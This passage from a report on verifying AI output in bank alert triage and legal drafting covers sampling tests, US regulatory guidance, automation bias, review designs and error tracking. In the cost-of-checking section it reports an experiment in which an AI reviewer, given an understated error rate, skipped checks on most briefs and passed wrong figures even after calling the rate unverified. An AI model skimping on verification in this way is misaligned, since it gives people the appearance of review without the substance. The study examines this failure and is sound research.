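When AI closes alerts without human approval, a bank can have senior investigators reopen a random sample. This is the equivalent of an elusion test in e-discovery. Suppose the AI receives 10,000 alerts in three months, closes 7,000 and sends the other 3,000 to analysts. Investigators reopen 300 of the closed alerts and find that every closure was right. (These figures are invented.)

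As with the lawyer's test of contract summaries under Opinion 512, a clean sample doesn't prove that the AI made no mistakes. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate *p* at which a sample of 300 would still contain no wrong closures one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

1% × 7,000 = 70 wrong closures

A quick approximation for any sample with no errors is to divide 3 by the sample size.

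Because most alerts never lead to a report, even a 1% error rate can mean that the AI discards a large share of those that should. If 400 of the original 10,000 alerts deserved a report, 70 wrong closures would be more than a sixth of them. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten wrong closures, the investigators would have to reopen about 1,800 alerts.

If the investigators recognise only half of the wrong closures they see, the upper limit doubles to about 2%, or 140 alerts. As in e-discovery, they should judge each alert before they see the AI's reason for closing it.

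A bank can get more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily, such as high-risk customers or alerts that the AI closed by a narrow margin. It then has to weight the results to estimate the overall rate. The bank shouldn't choose the whole sample based on the AI's confidence, because that would leave out cases where the AI was confident and wrong.

### Enforcement over alerts that nobody reviewed

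In the American enforcement actions that Redhead describes, the failure happened before any analyst saw an alert. FinCEN fined banks for capping alerts at the number their existing investigators could handle. The banks had narrowed the settings of their monitoring software and so missed suspicious activity that they should have reported. In March 2020 FinCEN announced a penalty against a bank official over such failures.

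Redhead also cites an analysis of regulatory fines in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific between 2015 and 2020, which found that 22% related to monitoring and reporting. Many of these involved badly managed software, including poor settings, unresolved data problems and undocumented tests, and some involved too little investigation. These cases do not provide a detection rate for analysts or show how a regulator would treat a bank whose AI wrongly closed an alert.

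They are still relevant to AI, because a score threshold can limit analysts' work just as a cap does. OCBC's threshold gave the best balance between precision and recall in testing, and also kept the queue within the analysts' capacity. The bank was sending analysts more alerts than before, so it had not cut their workload. But any bank that chooses a threshold partly to suit its staff numbers needs to examine some of the cases below the threshold. Otherwise it can't tell whether the system is more accurate or is leaving out cases that analysts should see but have no time to review.

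### What changed for American banks in 2026

In April 2026 the main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is faulty or misused. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on how to apply that guidance to anti-money-laundering systems. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should generally test a model before they use it, monitor it afterwards and compare its results with actual outcomes. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

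These principles apply to vendor software even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that buys a tool because of a claim about false positives should therefore test the claim on its own alerts. But the guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple rule-based software. If an American bank used OCBC's system, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the language model that explains the classifier's results to the analyst. The bank would have to choose controls for the language model under its general risk management.

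Checking results against what actually happened is also harder for money laundering than for loans. A bank eventually learns whether most borrowers repay, but the only recorded outcome of an alert may be the analyst's decision. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and still measure only how often its analysts agree with the AI.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Then, on 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess these newer systems. The framework uses the US government's current term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

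The framework judges risk by what would happen if a system failed, not by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, an AI that closes alerts needs stricter controls than one that summarises them for an analyst.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an OCC framework that covers both human approval and human monitoring. The right level of human involvement may depend on the consequences, how easily the bank can reverse them and how many decisions the system makes. Monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful failures as well as average performance, which suits wrongly closed alerts. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC prepared it with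 AI's help and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

Bank examiners are also asking more questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes similar scrutiny of AI agents by European regulators.

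EU and UK data-protection rules on automated decisions may also affect banks that use AI to investigate customers. The rules could apply if a bank closed the student's account based on an AI recommendation, because losing an account can seriously affect the customer. They would probably not apply if the AI wrongly dismissed the alert, because that would not harm the student. It would harm the fraud victims whose money passed through the account, but the decision was not about them.

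## Why do trained reviewers miss errors, and which review designs help?

People who know that AI makes mistakes still miss many of them. Seeing the AI's answer biases their judgment towards it, and an error is easy to overlook when most of the output is correct. The remedy with the best experimental support is to make reviewers think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to record their own answer first. But in the main experiment, people still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions. Hardly any of this research involved lawyers or bank analysts, so applying it to their work is mostly inference.

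### Warnings change some habits but not others

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check its output at least some of the time, though they may check less than they say. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results.

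Researchers at Boston University tested whether warnings make people check AI output more, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks. Students who read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check the AI's summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematics, and others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

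Teaching people how the technology works may not help much either. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this rate.

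Warnings sometimes work. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), an online experiment with 208 Korean adults, warning people about hallucination made them less likely to accept false AI-generated statements. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a warning lowered general trust in AI without significantly weakening the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the article's claims worked better, but only combining the correction with the warning removed the article's influence completely.

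A law firm might therefore do better to tell reviewers exactly which errors a tool made last month than to remind them that AI can be wrong, though none of these studies tested this on legal work.

### The AI's answer becomes the starting point

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information one receives and adjust too little. Many review systems encourage it by showing the reviewer the AI's answer to confirm or change.

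Officials in Catalonia work this way with RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, because the 3.2% covers all assessments and the system could be right about most of the prisoners it classifies as low-risk.

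Agudo and colleagues tested whether order matters by asking 150 laypeople in Spain to read witness testimony in three simulated criminal cases and judge how likely each defendant was to be guilty. About half saw an AI assessment before they judged, and the others judged first. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when they saw them before judging for themselves.

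*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three designs under "made to think first".

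| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that made people think first did not reduce overall accuracy, and they more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did far better on the same meals, getting 49% right, so much of the harm from wrong suggestions remained. The three designs did not differ significantly. A short delay may therefore work about as well as a recorded answer, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

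People may abandon an answer even after writing it down. In a simulation of drone warfare described in Scientific American, participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and their first answers were mostly right. When a robot disagreed, they changed their answers in most cases, even though its feedback was random.

People can also be too reluctant to change their answers. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology physicians who first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer in only 64.3% of decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants changed few of their answers. Knowing the program's error rate may have made them cautious, but a law firm can seldom give its reviewers that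 number.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's suits narrow questions. A court attorney could note whether a file proves the date of the last payment, then open the AI's recommendation. A lawyer can't reasonably write a whole brief to check an AI's draft, but could spend ten minutes beforehand listing the main arguments and the cases it ought to cite. The list would help the lawyer notice what the draft left out.

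### Rare errors are easier to miss

Most psychology studies of how people search for rare things use images, such as X-rays of luggage. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect.

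*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one possible cause of those misses.

Better AI tools could therefore make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain, though the total number of missed errors could still fall. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so people missed about one-twelfth as many targets per hundred bags.

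Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Searchers may also get used to answering "nothing here" and answer too quickly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older experiments on vigilance used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A legal brief also stays in view, so a reviewer who misses a false quotation could have looked longer.

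One research team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also caused more false alarms.

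In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, offering larger rewards for some targets than for others helped people find rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with known answers worked no better than having two people screen each case. An office that plants errors in ordinary work should therefore not assume that this will also keep its reviewers alert.

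The mind-wandering study makes it plausible that shorter sessions and more varied work would help if attention drifts, but it compared rare and common targets, not short and long sessions. Reading a contract also differs from scanning an X-ray, because the reader has to understand the text to recognise an error. An office could easily test the idea by comparing how many errors its reviewers find early and late in the day.

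### Fluent writing and plausible citations

Bad writing is often a sign of other errors, but AI-generated text usually reads well whether or not it is true, so reviewers lose that clue. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies or when the AI provided sources. The second finding supports linking each claim directly to the passages behind it.

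But citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. The dermatology physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. Apparent support also helped them correct their own mistakes. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of decisions if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they didn't.

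Reviewers had some reason to trust a supported answer. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where the majority saw support and 65.8% of those where it did not. But support was so common that these percentages imply about 11 wrong answers with apparent support and 13 without. A reviewer who closely checked only the unsupported answers would skip nearly half of the wrong ones.

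A useful link opens the exact passage, so the reviewer reads the court's words and not just the AI's description of them. The Los Angeles assistant worked this way, but students still accepted some of its wrong recommendations. A reviewer could also read the passage first, write down what it establishes, and then compare that with the claim in the draft. This would apply the idea of thinking first to a single citation, but these studies did not test it.

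### What the draft leaves out

Links in an AI's output can't lead a reviewer to a case that the AI never found. Williams reports that a New York judge called "jurisdictional slippage" a major problem in AI-generated filings. The term covers, among other things, ignoring Appellate Division decisions that control the outcome.

Reviewers who are new to a subject find omissions especially hard to notice. Stetson University's *Why Does My Lawyer Brain Defer to AI?* describes a defence lawyer in a child sexual assault case who asked an AI tool to suggest a cross-examination because they had never questioned that type of expert. The lawyer who wrote the article warned that the suggested questions might open the door to damaging testimony under Pennsylvania's rules. The tool left out this warning, and someone who needs it to supply the questions is unlikely to notice the omission.

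Checklists help reviewers catch omissions that somebody has foreseen. "Which decisions of this court control the point, and does the draft cite them?" is a better item than "Is anything missing?" because the reviewer has to consult another source to answer it, rather than just reread the draft and say no. The Los Angeles trial provided weak evidence that a checklist helps, but could not separate the checklist's effect from that of extra time.

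Independent research can find omissions that a checklist doesn't cover. According to Williams, the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI-generated research with human research. To avoid anchoring, the researcher should start from the client's facts before seeing the AI's list of cases. This duplicates some of the work the tool was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for questions that could decide the case.

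### Too little time and unclear responsibility

High workload makes automation bias worse. In a 2026 review quoted by Stetson University, Romeo and Conti explain that busy people may "reallocate attention to manual tasks, neglecting the automation". A lawyer with a filing due at midnight may spend the last hour writing the argument and leave the AI's citations unchecked because they look finished.

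People catch more AI errors when they try harder, but not all of them. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, researchers gave people feedback on each answer and paid them for correct ones. Scientific American reports that both measures made people less likely to follow faulty AI, but neither stopped them completely.

Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody checks, as with the four lawyers in *Withers*. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must explicitly assign oversight to particular people, train them, and give them time and resources. The overseer must understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so.

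For a court filing, this suggests naming one person who confirms that each check took place and can delay the filing if one was missed. That person should not be a junior employee, who might have to overrule a partner shortly before the deadline.

The case for a named checker rests on argument and accounts of failures, not on a controlled comparison. A client can also lose by missing a deadline, so the firm needs a rule for when time runs out, such as removing any cited authority that nobody has read.

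### When does a check pay for itself?

Nobody can check everything exhaustively. In principle, a check pays when:

error probability × harm avoided > cost of the check

The harm avoided is the harm an escaped error would cause, multiplied by the share of errors the check catches.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this reasoning in an experiment on briefs that each contain nine financial figures. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, and an error that reaches the client results in 600 lost minutes. If the check catches every error, it saves time on average when the chance of an error in the brief is above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). If it catches only half, the threshold doubles to 9%.

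The threshold is much lower when a check is quick and an error takes a long time to put right. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a lawyer needs five minutes to look up a case and 40 hours to explain and correct a citation to one that doesn't exist. Looking up the case then saves time on average if the chance that it doesn't exist is more than about 0.2%.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on whose harm is counted. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-generated briefs because sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This is a reasonable account of the incentive, but some lawyers still skip the check. When a bank wrongly closes a fraud alert, much of the harm falls on fraud victims, so a bank that counts only its own losses will check too little.

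Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft that may contain one serious error. The model assumes that the chance of not yet having found the error shrinks by the same proportion every minute. The best checking time is then:

checking time = *k* × ln(*q* ÷ *t*), where *t* = *k* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

Here *q* is the chance that the draft is wrong, *k* is the average time it takes to find an error, *c* is the harm from an escaped error and *r* is the time it takes to repair one. If *q* is below the threshold *t*, checking isn't worth the time. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and letting it through does harm equivalent to 600 minutes, *t* is about 0.85%. This is lower than 4.5% because the reviewer can stop after a minute or two and doesn't have to choose between a complete check and none.

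With those costs, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, but less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. The share of errors caught falls from about 92% to 15%, but 0.85% of drafts go out wrong in both cases. A better tool makes the work faster but not more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. A firm that wants fewer escaped errors should make checking easier, for example with links to sources, or give more weight to the harm that errors cause.

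In the model, reviewers know the tool's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they don't, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs, which another AI had drafted. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of harm.

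Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested one AI model that had the costs written into its instructions, so its results are not direct evidence about people. But it shows that a careful calculation can lead to a bad decision if a vendor understates the error rate.

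### Does checking cancel out the time AI saves?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers must check by hand, so the net value of using AI is often negligible. They must check because they have a duty not to mislead the court, and because the tools are opaque and have no direct connection to reality. Yuvaraj calls this argument a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025).

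Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data. A reader replied in a comment that confirming a case does not exist can take a long time, and that a traditional search would not have produced the case. Both sides argue mainly from experience.

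AI saves time only if instructing it, checking its work and fixing it take less time than the person would need to do and check the work alone. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where checking means redoing the work, as in a search for missing precedents, but it fails where checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when a link leads straight to a date in a 55-page file. In the Los Angeles trial, students worked faster with AI even with their checking time included.

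Review time also limits how much time an organisation can save by using AI. Lijo reanalyses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with industry experts. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. Even if every AI draft were acceptable, the work could be at most about 3.6 times faster, not the "roughly 100x" that OpenAI advertised. If experts had to redo every draft that was worse than their own, the work would be only 1.12 times faster. These figures are for GPT-5. A newer model would produce fewer drafts that need redoing but would not by itself shorten the review.

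Some apparent savings exist only because people check too little. In a study of management consultants that Lijo reanalyses, the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who used it after some training in writing prompts took 26.2 minutes, while those without AI took 37.7. But only 60.0% of the trained GPT-4 users got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. They saved 11.5 minutes each and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. The saving was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, and in law it can easily take longer.

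AI can also be worth using when it saves no time. Physicians in another of the studies spent about two minutes longer per case with AI and scored higher on their reasoning. Time sheets don't record the benefit when a lawyer finds a better precedent in the same number of hours.

### Full review, risk tiers or a second reader?

An office that can't check everything thoroughly can check risky documents more closely than safe ones. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) proposes a version of this for students, who would verify every reference that a model generates but only a 25% sample of the data that a tool extracts directly from a paper. The proposal is untested, and sampling leaves any errors in the other 75% uncorrected.

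An invented example shows how the options compare. A firm uses AI to draft 1,000 letters. Errors occur in 10% of the 200 complex letters and 1% of the 800 routine ones, so there are 28 errors. One reading takes ten minutes per letter and catches 70% of the errors. A second reader misses 60% of the errors that the first reader missed. Under risk tiers, the firm reads all the complex letters and a random tenth of the routine ones.

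| Review design | Hours | Errors that escape | What it is least likely to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | 47 | 13.4 | Errors in the 720 unread letters |
| One reader for every letter | 167 | 8.4 | Errors that look right to that reader |
| One reader for every letter, two for complex ones | 200 | 6.0 | Errors that look right to both readers |
| Two readers for every letter | 333 | 5.0 | Errors that look right to both readers |

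Moving from risk tiers to full review takes another 120 hours and catches about five more errors, or one for every 24 hours. Adding a second reader for the complex letters catches one more error for every 14 hours, while adding one for the routine letters catches one for about every 139 hours. On these numbers, a firm with limited time should have two people read its complex letters before it has one person read all the routine ones.

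Risk tiers work only if the firm puts documents in the right tier. If 5% of the routine letters were wrong instead of 1%, about 43 errors would go uncaught. The random tenth gives some protection, because the reader would expect to find about three errors in it instead of one at most. Before the firm stops reading a type of document, it also needs evidence that the error rate is low. By Lijo's calculation, the firm would need about 67 drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%.

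A second reader is more valuable if they work differently from the first. Two people who read the same polished draft can both accept a plausible misstatement, and the second may read less carefully because the first has already signed. The second reader should therefore not see the first one's conclusions. AI checkers can do the first check for invented cases, which leaves people more time to read the sources.

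None of the designs in the table reliably finds omissions, because everyone starts from the draft letter. To find a missing fact or precedent, the second person would have to work from the client's file without seeing the draft. If that took an hour per letter, it would take 200 hours for the 200 complex letters, as much time as the whole third design. The firm could do it for only the 20 letters with the most at stake, which would take 20 hours.

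## How do organisations learn what their AI tools get wrong?

An organisation learns from an AI error when it finds the cause, changes something and checks that the change worked. A log of reviewers' corrections is the obvious starting point, but it omits the errors they missed, so a careful office and a careless one can have identical logs. Several law firms and judges have changed their procedures after public failures, but a search found no before-and-after error rates for any of these changes.

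### From correcting a document to changing a procedure

Suppose a lawyer notices that an AI draft relies on a case that a higher court has since overruled. The lawyer replaces the case and files the brief. This protects the client, but nobody else at the firm knows that the tool makes this mistake. Institutional learning means recording and using experience so that an organisation's later decisions improve, even when staff change. With an AI tool, that involves five steps:

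1. Record the task, the tool and its version, the output, the correction and what happened later.
2. Classify the error, for example as a misstated holding or an omission.
3. Find out why it happened and, if anyone missed it, why they did.
4. Change the tool, the task or the review.
5. Test again.

The third step is easy to skip, but it matters because the same error can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. The table lists some possible causes of the error involving the overruled case.

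| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The tool's database is out of date | Use another database for that area of law |
| The instructions did not say which state's law applies | Change the template |
| The reviewer checked that the case exists, but not whether it is still good law | Add the question to the checklist |
| Somebody used AI to revise the brief after the citation check | Move the check to the end |

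*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes one person's detailed log of failures in a system of AI coding agents. Each entry gives the date, the type of failure, how it came to light, the fix and whether that type of failure happened again. The author counted a failure as "not recurring" only if at least seven days had passed since the fix, and marked unclear cases "unknown". A second AI model reclassified all the incidents without seeing the first labels, and the author checked 30 entries by hand.

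A law firm would do better to count documents without errors than days without errors, because an error-free week means little if the firm files only one appeal a month.

In the 1970s the management theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, in which people in an organisation correct an error but keep the same rules and goals, from double-loop learning, in which they also question those rules and goals. Replacing the overruled case is single-loop learning. Adding a citation check goes further, but the firm might also need to ask whether its lawyers have time to check everything that AI lets them produce, or whether they should use the tool for appeals at all. The lawyer in *Leiske* fell short of even single-loop learning, because they removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements.

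In safety research, a near miss is an error that somebody catches before it does harm. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital incident reporting, explains why near misses are worth recording. Many of them usually precede a serious accident and have the same causes, and the people who were there can describe conditions they might soon forget. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* traces this idea to H. W. Heinrich's accident research in the 1930s. It also describes a later model, under which managers should examine the systems that shape people's behaviour and not just blame individuals.

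Each AI error that a reviewer catches can serve as a warning, but caught errors may differ from the ones that escape. Reviewers can easily catch invented cases but not missing precedents, so a log of 200 corrections could consist almost entirely of errors that seldom reach a court. Reporting errors also does not guarantee improvement. According to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, reviews have consistently found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems made patients safer.

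### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate combines real corrections with needless ones:

override rate = tool error rate × detection rate + correct-output rate × needless-change rate

The correct-output rate is the share of outputs that are correct, and the needless-change rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change. In two hypothetical offices, reviewers needlessly change 2% of correct outputs. In Office A, the tool gets 10% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. In Office B, the tool gets 5% wrong and reviewers catch 98% of the errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs in each office.

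| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 49 |
| Correct outputs changed needlessly | 18 | 19 |
| Total overrides | 68 | 68 |
| Errors that escape | 50 | 1 |

Both offices have an override rate of 6.8%, but errors that escaped review make up 5% of outputs in Office A and 0.1% in Office B. Sorting the overrides into real and needless corrections would not reveal this difference, because Office A made 50 real corrections and Office B made 49. The escaped errors are among the 932 outputs that each office accepted, which a correction log does not cover.

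Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose Office A's override rate falls to 4%. The manager can't tell from the fall alone whether the tool has improved or the reviewers have become careless. If the tool's error rate has fallen from 10% to about 4%, about 2% of outputs are now escaped errors. If the error rate is still 10% but the reviewers now catch only 22% of errors, nearly 8% of outputs are escaped errors.

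According to Williams, a playbook in the New York state bar's report on access to justice nevertheless tells legal aid organisations to record the share of outputs that reviewers accept the first time.

A log with few recorded errors can also lead people to check less. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. They argue that reliance grows each time the system seems to work, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. Their paper presents a framework and no new data, but Office A shows how this could happen, because its staff accept 932 outputs and may never hear about the 50 that are wrong.

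### Finding the errors that nobody corrected

The most direct way to tell the offices apart is blind re-review, in which a second person checks a random sample of accepted outputs without knowing what the first reviewer thought. It works like an elusion test in e-discovery. A sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about five errors in Office A and probably none in Office B. A second reviewer who catches every error would have about a 0.4% chance of finding none in Office A's sample, and one who catches only half would have about a 7% chance.

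Two independent reviews of the same documents can also give a rough estimate of the errors that both people missed:

estimated errors = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

If the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 36. Together they found 34, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

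Seeded errors measure the detection rate itself. If someone plants 40 known errors in Office A's drafts and the reviewers find 20, the detection rate is about 50%. The office can then combine this with its log:

tool errors = real corrections ÷ detection rate = 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100

Reviewers caught half of the 40 planted errors and corrected 50 real ones, which suggests that another 50 real errors escaped. With only 40 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 34% and 66%, so between about 26 and 97 real errors could have escaped. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An office that plants only citations to invented cases won't learn how well its reviewers notice missing precedents.

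Forensic science offers a working model. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock cases into its ordinary work, in areas including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the mock cases would look real. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that the tests are kept secret because analysts who know they are being tested may behave differently, which can make them look more accurate than they are in routine work.

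A bank could copy this fairly easily by adding mock alerts to its queue. A law firm has to be more careful, because a planted error in a live brief could reach the court. It could use copies of finished matters, or have someone keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that they are all gone before the document leaves the office.

Seeded errors and re-review test the human reviewers. To test the tool alone, an office needs a fixed set of tasks with known answers that it can rerun whenever something changes.

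### Alaska's test questions

Alaska's court system has published an unusually detailed account of testing an AI tool. Its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant, helps people with probate, the legal process of transferring a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the team expected to finish in three months but took more than 15. One problem was that the chatbot hallucinated. When the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school.

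The team wrote 91 questions to test the chatbot, such as which form to use to transfer the title to a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, staff asked each question, recorded the answer and judged whether it was accurate and clear. The developer, LawDroid, then refined the chatbot, and the team tested it again.

People had to judge every answer, which took too long with 91 questions. The team cut the list to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast. The shorter list includes complicated questions, basic ones that people are likely to ask often, and questions the chatbot had previously got wrong.

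A list like this is good for checking whether old errors have come back, but it is too short to estimate an overall error rate. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. With 91 questions, that limit would be about 3%. A high score also means less if the developer has adjusted the chatbot until it passes those questions, so the team would need new ones too.

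Neither account gives the number of wrong answers in each round, so outsiders can't tell how much the chatbot improved. But the court changed its goal as well as the software, which in Argyris's terms is double-loop learning. It had wanted the chatbot to do what its helpline staff do, but its administrative director, Stacey Marz, told NBC News that the team was no longer confident the chatbot could.

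Other published evaluations include Redgrave's test of AI document review and OCBC's trial of its money-mule system, but law offices usually keep their pilots private.

### Why an update calls for another test

A new version of an AI tool can be better on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 93. The new version may have fixed eight of the old errors and introduced five new ones. A reviewer who has learned where the old version fails would then be checking mostly for errors that have been fixed, and could miss the new ones.

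*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the term "negative flips" for answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of small models with publicly available weights on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding. On one coding test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of those. Larger commercial models may have fewer negative flips.

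They also looked for signs that an answer had changed for the worse, such as the new model's confidence. No single sign worked best for every task and update. Many also require access to a model's internal workings, which a law firm doesn't have with a commercial tool. Retesting is therefore a safer way to find the new mistakes than relying on these signs.

Model updates may be especially likely to affect requirements that nobody has written down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of the cases examined. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the instructions left unstated. For example, one minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. If a firm relies on a tool to mention unfavourable precedents without being told to, an update could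 stop it from doing so without anyone noticing. Adding the requirement to the instructions and the test set should reduce this risk.

Providers don't always announce changes to their models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. These models are now old, but silent changes are still a problem. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that companies offering models over the internet rarely give customers precise version numbers. An office that can't record the version can at least record the date and regularly run the same small test.

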